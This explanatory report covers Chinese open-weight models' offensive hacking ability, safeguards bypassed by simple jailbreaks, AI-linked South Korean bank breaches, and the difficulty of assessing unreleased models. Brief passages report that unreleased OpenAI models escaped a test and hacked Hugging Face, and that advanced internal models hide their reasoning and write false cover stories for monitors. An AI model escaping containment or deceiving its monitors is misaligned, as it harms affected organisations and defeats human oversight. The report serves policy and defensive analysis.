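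GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview but was still behind the best American models of August. In July those models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while GLM-5.3 did so on seven in the Japanese test.

ExploitBench may overstate all the models' abilities, because its flaws are public and training data may have included descriptions of them. In a separate test by Irregular, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorized code too, so the effect on the gap is unclear. But memorization can't explain all of GLM-5.3's results, because Anthropic's researchers, working with the model, found previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, in wireless and graphics drivers, and in network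 devices.

The shorter estimate is safer for deciding how soon to repair a system, because an attacker will use a model for whatever it does best and can do the rest by hand.

### Weak safeguards

Several organisations have found that the Chinese models' safeguards do little against hacking requests. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. The French nonprofit SaferAI had found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

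People who download the weights can remove the safeguards, so Z.ai's two weeks of extra safety work probably did more for its own service than for the published model. The delay was more useful to the security partners, who got the model before criminals did.

### What defenders did with the time

Officials gave plenty of warning. British ministers wrote to business leaders within about a week of the Mythos Preview announcement. In June, about two months before GLM-5.3, UK AISI warned that open models could soon have hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos (MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Also in June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a call to action. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to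 get basic security right and to use AI to defend themselves.

Defenders found 10,000 vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing, but it is harder to say how many were repaired. Each one needed a fix, which every user then had to install. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months.

GLM-5.3 makes delays in delivering security fixes more dangerous. Developers of open-source software often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and attackers can use it to work out the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn a browser's published fixes into working exploits during that interval. Software makers therefore have to shorten the interval for every future fix, as well as clear the backlog of old flaws.

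Few organisations can fix every flaw at once, so the Japanese institute suggests using model tests to help decide which to fix first. When a new open model succeeds on a task, a security team would confirm which flaw it used, then check whether its organisation runs the affected software, whether outsiders can reach it, and whether the fix is installed. These findings would supplement existing lists of severe flaws and of flaws that attackers are already using. The institute has not tested whether the method helps teams set better priorities, and it warns against postponing a repair just because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

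### The South Korean bank breaches

On 30 September 2026, the first of a series of break-ins at South Korean financial firms came to light. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the break-ins exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more firms. About 40,000 were customers of Yegaram Savings Bank and 25,727 were customers of Shinhan Bank, one of the country's largest. The stolen records included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan details, which would help a fraudster pose as the bank. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission said there was no sign that anyone had taken data that could be used directly for payments.

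The evidence suggests but does not prove that AI was involved. Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-language tool that automates break-ins, on a server that the attackers probably used. President Lee Jae Myung said on 6 October that AI appeared to have played a part, and police opened a full investigation (CNA's *South Korea's Lee says AI appears to have been used* (2026)). Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, doubted that people alone could have attacked so many firms within days.

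It is less certain which model the attacker used. The US House report on Chinese models says it was reportedly one of DeepSeek's. But *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (The Korea Times, 2026) says ARTEX can connect to models from DeepSeek, OpenAI or Anthropic. Traces of the tool therefore don't identify the model or, as Lim cautioned, the attacker's country. If the attacker used a closed model, its developer may have records of the requests and could close the account. A model run on the attacker's own computers would give its developer no such records.

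The banks' weaknesses were ordinary. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) describes attackers probing systems used by employees, contractors and loan agents instead of the core banking networks, and probably trying passwords stolen elsewhere. The attacks described in these accounts did not require a model as good at writing exploits as Mythos Preview.

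This fits the security researcher Saxe's argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals gain most from a fairly good model that they can run with nobody watching and use at every stage of an attack. If Saxe is right, officials who track only when open models match the leading models will miss attacks that weaker models already make possible.

The banks were also slow to detect the breaches. Shinhan took more than 15 hours, Hana Bank almost 42 and KB Kookmin Bank almost 68, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*. Together the three had spent about $92 million on information security the year before. The financial regulator then sent about 500 firms the internet addresses that the attackers had used and gave them until 8 October to finish emergency checks. Firms could have done many of those checks, such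 as testing whether a loan agents' website verifies who is logging in, at any time since April.

### Assessments within 72 hours

The Washington think tank CNAS wants governments to warn people sooner. Its report *Red Lines* (2026), which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. The assessment would cover weaknesses such as vulnerability to jailbreaking and agent hijacking. The report also proposes that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issue alerts, that companies share threat information through a new centre, and that allied governments coordinate their responses.

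CAISI, which is part of the department, has never been that fast with the models it has tested publicly:

| Model | Time from release to CAISI's published results |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 8 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 7 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | 7 days, with UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | About 5 weeks from the announcement, or 3 from the weights |

Speed matters because criminals can download an open model the day it is released. A company that first heard about GLM-5.2 from CAISI's report had already been exposed to it for a month.

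But the Japanese test shows the risk of rushing. An agency with a 72-hour deadline might well have published the first score of 0.61 and told companies that GLM-5.3 was worse at hacking than its predecessor. The corrected run of 41 tasks took a total of 74 hours and 28 minutes of working time. Testers can run tasks in parallel, but they also need time to read the records, find mistakes and start again.

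A more realistic rule would be to publish a short preliminary result quickly and correct it later, as UK AISI and CAISI did with their Kimi K3 assessment, which they updated on 12 August. The first version should report only what the model managed to do, because a success on the second day is good evidence of a dangerous ability, but a failure that early may only mean that the testers chose the wrong settings.

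Governments could also start testing earlier, when a model first becomes available as a service, and may then finish before anyone can download it. Moonshot AI left 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and the date it had promised for the weights, and Z.ai left two weeks. This depends on the developer leaving such an interval, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro's weights at launch. For GLM-5.3, testers would also have needed Z.ai to accept them as security partners.

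### How open weights help defenders

Open models also help people respond to attacks. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test that went wrong, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests. Investigating an attack involves reading malicious code, which can trigger safeguards meant to stop people from planning one. A company can also keep confidential records private during an investigation by running an open model on its own computers.

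Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 that it rates as high or critical. It offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Open weights matter most to defenders outside the United States, because Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

For some defensive work, the open models may already be the better choice. In November, the Israeli company A Security tested seven models on specially built websites with 14 planted flaws each. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, a difference of one flaw in 14. The difference in cost was much larger, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw for DeepSeek and between $9.54 and $31.85 for the closed models. These figures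 leave out part of the cost of a full scan, and the test did not include Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

Uren, writing in Lawfare in June, concluded that governments should put less effort into export bans and compulsory safeguards and more into securing computer systems, because keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". The months after April support the advice to secure systems more than the advice to put less effort into restrictions. Anthropic's restrictions could not hold for long, but defenders used the delay to find thousands of flaws before GLM-5.3 was available to attackers. Hospitals and small banks without security staff could not have used either model themselves, and depend on their software suppliers to find and fix the flaws and on someone to install the updates.

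## Unreleased models: what public testing cannot show

CAISI and UK AISI could measure Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 because Chinese developers let outsiders use them. A model that stays inside its developer's data centres does not appear in rankings or public estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models. American companies have unreleased models that are stronger than anything they sell. Most claims about unreleased Chinese models are guesswork.

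### Why the best public model is not the frontier

Developers have a model for some time before their customers do, because they have to test it and build safeguards. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI said that after internal tests it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). More than three weeks later, it was still promising a broad release soon. It planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anyone who tested the first public version would therefore have underestimated what OpenAI had.

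Other models never go on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on 14 August. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily, alongside Mythos 5, for coding, agent work and generating data. They noticed an improvement on many tasks, but it was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. A government that received those test results could not have seen the gains in them either.

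By November the difference between internal and public models seems to have grown. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some people want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

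These sources are anonymous, and employees who want to slow development have a reason to talk to reporters. But one result is public. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with a research version of Claude that Anthropic has not released, and that the communities around the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof. The proof is strong evidence of the model's mathematical ability but much weaker evidence about its abilities in hacking or biology.

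All the estimates of China's lag in earlier sections compare models that outsiders can use. To compare the best models on each side, an analyst would need two more numbers:

full gap = public gap + American reserve − Chinese reserve.

"Reserve" here means how many months a country's internal models are ahead of its public ones. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind, and ChinaTalk's estimate of the American reserve is about two months. The full gap, including internal models, would therefore be eight months if Chinese developers had no reserve and four months if they had a four-month reserve.

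### What American officials hear about internal models

Under CAISI's testing agreements, companies decide which unreleased models to share. The 30-day preview in Executive Order 14409 comes before a developer gives a model to other trusted partners, so it may never happen if the developer keeps the model to itself. California's SB 53 goes further in one respect, by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

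Companies do volunteer some findings. On 3 December, officials repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The government could hardly have made that assessment without details from the companies.

Some members of Congress seem to know less. After Mills' article appeared, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees who were raising the alarm (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*).

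NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the White House's new AI task force plans to have companies warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the task force's charter reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require such warnings. The warnings would cover an escape like the one in which unreleased OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. But a company might have nothing to report about a new model that had caused no trouble, however capable it was.

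### What outsiders know about unreleased Chinese models

There is little firm evidence about Chinese developers' unreleased models. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 for at least two weeks before it published the weights, and Alibaba has not published the weights of Qwen4-Max. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including some that developers had not yet released (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*). So Chinese developers, like American ones, have models in preparation, but this evidence does not show how good those models are.

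Assessments of unreleased models rest on inference. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not public, so the true gap between American and Chinese models could be smaller or larger than comparisons suggest. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, thinks it quite possible that China privately has very good models, and calls it "arrogant and foolish" to assume that Americans have the best (Axios' *Global AI wars*). His warning against complacency is reasonable, but he offers no evidence that such models exist.

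However, Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, predicted in the summer that China would have a "Fable-class" model before the first quarter of 2027, according to Axios' *Three big AI trends collide*. Unless he was keeping one secret, Z.ai did not have such a model when he made the forecast.

A large secret lead would also be hard to build. Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones, and they win customers by releasing good models quickly. Barnett points out that few researchers can advance the frontier, so other countries might notice if a government recruited the best of them for a secret programme. Recruitment will become a less useful clue as AI systems do more of the research. A small project could also escape notice, since DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 chips.

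Chinese developers probably have unreleased models that are better than their public ones. Those models are much less likely to be better than the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, but public tests cannot rule that out.

### What testers would lose if China closed its models

CAISI's tests of Chinese models have depended on open weights, because running the models on its own servers keeps the test questions private. With the weights, CAISI can also retest an old model whenever it has a better test.

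In the talks Reuters described, China's commerce ministry discussed limits on both closed and open models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials had not settled the scope, and the limits might apply only to future models. A group of Chinese legal experts had suggested one design in May. Basic open-source tools would require only a filing, more advanced ones would need a security review, and the state would bar the most sensitive models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. The export controls China drafted in October are milder, because foreigners could still use covered models through websites and APIs.

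| Foreign access | What CAISI could still do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Test the model on its own servers | – |
| API only | Test the model as a customer | Secrecy of its questions, and certainty about which model answered |
| None | Retest old downloads and read Chinese results | Direct measurement of new models |

If CAISI had only API access, every question it asked would pass through the developer's computers. The developer could then train its next model on the questions from a held-out benchmark. It might also recognise CAISI's account and answer with a weaker model.

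If outsiders had no access to new Chinese models, charts of the gap could become seriously misleading. Suppose the best Chinese model that outsiders can test is six months behind when Beijing closes access, and both countries then keep improving at the same rate. Six months later, the newest Chinese model that CAISI can test will be 12 months behind. The real gap will still be six months, but an official reading the chart might conclude that China was falling further behind.

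Keeping new models from criminals would give defenders more time to prepare. But defenders would be worse off against Chinese state hackers, because the state could still use the models while foreign security teams could not try them on their own systems first.

The loss could be mutual. According to Axios, American officials have held very preliminary talks about restricting Chinese access to US models.

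### What Washington has asked its intelligence agencies to do

When a developer will not let outsiders test a model, governments have to rely more on intelligence. In October 2024 President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, also called NSM-25. It gave officials 90 days to review whether intelligence priorities did enough to identify foreign threats to the American AI industry. The review was meant to protect American AI from foreign spies rather than to assess foreign models' abilities. The memorandum also told the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and a classified annex dealt with adversaries' use of AI.

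In June 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 and replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which deals more directly with foreign models. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI technologies that threaten American security or competitiveness, from chips and data centres to models and their uses. The State Department must plan how to share the findings with allies. This task has no deadline, although many others in the memorandum have deadlines of 90 or 120 days.

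The same memorandum orders agencies to close the gap between the AI available to the public and to national security staff. Some analysts studying foreign models may therefore have had weaker tools than a member of the public with an AI subscription.

In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress provided for an AI Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon, whose duties include assessing how rivals are pursuing advanced AI.

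On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). In mid-October, *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the force had adopted its charter. The charter reportedly allows 120 days for a report to Trump on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. If the 120 days began when the force adopted the charter, the report is due around 12 February 2027.

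Most of the task force's reported work concerns dangers at home, such as threats to banks, energy and water supplies. But because the intelligence chief is in charge, findings about foreign models should at least reach the officials who make decisions.

### What intelligence can add and how it fails

A source inside a Chinese developer could give an agency internal test results, which would show how good an unreleased model is, as well as chip orders and training plans, which would help predict the next one. If several well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved to a guarded site, that might be the first sign of a secret project.

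The public sees little of what governments learn about unreleased models. The American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and said it aimed to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. Such statements contain almost no information about the models Chinese companies have not released.

Agencies withhold evidence to protect their sources, which also makes their mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Outsiders could spot the impossible dates in September's advisory on distillation only because the agencies had named the models they said DeepSeek copied. An error in a classified estimate might go uncorrected for much longer.

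Analysts also tend to assume that foreigners think as they do, a mistake known as mirror-imaging. In 1998 American intelligence failed to foresee India's nuclear tests. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led a review of the failure, blamed it partly on the assumption that Indian leaders would weigh the consequences as Americans would. An analyst today might assume that because Anthropic hides its best models, Z.ai does too.

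Chinese officials can make the same mistake. According to Reuters, they worry that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. This is plausible, but officials used to Chinese companies' obligations to the state may overestimate how readily an American company would help. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

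A third problem is worst-case bias. An analyst who misses a threat can expect more blame than one who exaggerates it. In the late 1950s many American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that it had very few. Satellites cannot photograph a model's abilities, so a similar mistake about AI could take longer to correct. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. An agency whose director believes this may find it easier to report that China is close behind than far behind.

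Agencies can also underestimate foreign models. Axios reported in June that Chinese and Japanese models had come closer to Mythos, and faster, than intelligence agencies had expected. Public tests help agencies discover such errors because they can compare last year's forecasts with the results for this year's downloadable models. If China stopped making its models downloadable, agencies would lose this check and depend more on forecasts.

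### The June 2026 export controls and the incentive to hide

American companies may also have reasons not to disclose their best models. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic shut out American customers too because it could not separate them from foreign ones at short notice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that another American company had prompted the letter by warning officials of a way around the safeguards.

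Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. It ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5 returned the next day, but for some routine tasks, including coding, it would fall back to the older Opus 4.8 (RANE (2026)).

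The law firm Mayer Brown calls the department's use of its powers novel. The department had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and its published advice had said for years that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A company reading the rules could not have predicted the letter and would have trouble predicting which ability might prompt the next one. Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish technical thresholds so that developers know what concerns it.

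Axios reported on 25 June 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). OpenAI planned a limited launch, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

Axios suggested that the best American companies might now be wary of showing their most capable models. An American official told Axios the opposite, saying the controls had been "effective" in making Anthropic work with the administration. Both could be true, because a company has reason to show officials less if it fears restrictions and more if they already distrust it.

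The department acted against models that Anthropic had already released, not against one it had shown to testers in confidence. A company's safest response is therefore to delay release and use the model internally, where outsiders can't test it. This still carries some risk, because the June letter also covered foreign employees.

So far there is little sign that the controls silenced companies. Within nine weeks of the letter, OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra and Anthropic disclosed Model 2. But if either company had said nothing, outsiders would probably not have noticed.

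The government could promise not to restrict a model merely because its developer had shown it to testers. Companies would then have less to fear from testing, but if officials found a serious danger, the promise might prevent them from using their best means of dealing with it.

### Evaluators inside companies

A government evaluator based at Anthropic could examine Model 2 without waiting for the company to send it. Barnett and the draft SAFE AI Act both favour placing officials inside companies. These officials could follow training runs, read incident records and see how staff use internal models. Anthropic's position supports part of the case for this. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

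The nearest existing arrangement is the voluntary accord that AI companies signed with Trump in late September. Under the milestones that CNA lists, companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. A committee of each company's board should review compliance by the end of January. The companies hire the auditors themselves, and the milestones don't include a report to the government.

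Companies have good reasons to resist government evaluators. An evaluator who knows a frontier developer's methods is an obvious target for foreign spies and could take those methods to a competitor. Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may also come to share its view of the risks. The government already struggles to hire testers, and it would need teams at several companies at once.

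The models may also mislead the evaluators, which is a harder problem. Mills' sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An evaluator would have better access than CAISI does now, but no better way of detecting this deception than the company's own researchers have. Evaluators would still learn that the model exists and what the company uses it for, which the government may not know today.

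### Verification between states

American evaluators cannot work at Z.ai unless Beijing agrees. The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, and in May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups. He said the talks were possible because the United States was ahead. Trump officials have also considered a new AI vetting body that might include other countries. Neither plan, as described, would let one state check another's claims about its internal models.

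Barnett's proposal for restraining AI development would require such checks. States would move their AI chips into monitored data centres, where equipment would distinguish training from ordinary use. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly about their work. If nobody trusted the equipment, a state could switch off its chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but it would also lose the income from running models.

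These measures would be better at showing that a state has something than that it does not. China could prove that it had a strong model by demonstrating it, but it would have to open military data centres and classified research programmes to prove that it had no better one, or convince Washington that no such sites or programmes existed. A state might also stockpile chips before an agreement began.

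Inspectors would need to catch a secret model during training. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. The weights of the top open models take up around a terabyte, so a copy would fit on a portable disk.

Demonstrations also carry risks. If the United States showed Chinese inspectors what Mythos could do, the inspectors might learn which software flaws it finds, and its answers could be used to train Chinese models. The two governments could instead begin by reporting only large training runs, which would be easier to check if data centres were monitored. Each would then know roughly when to expect a new model from the other, but not how good it was.
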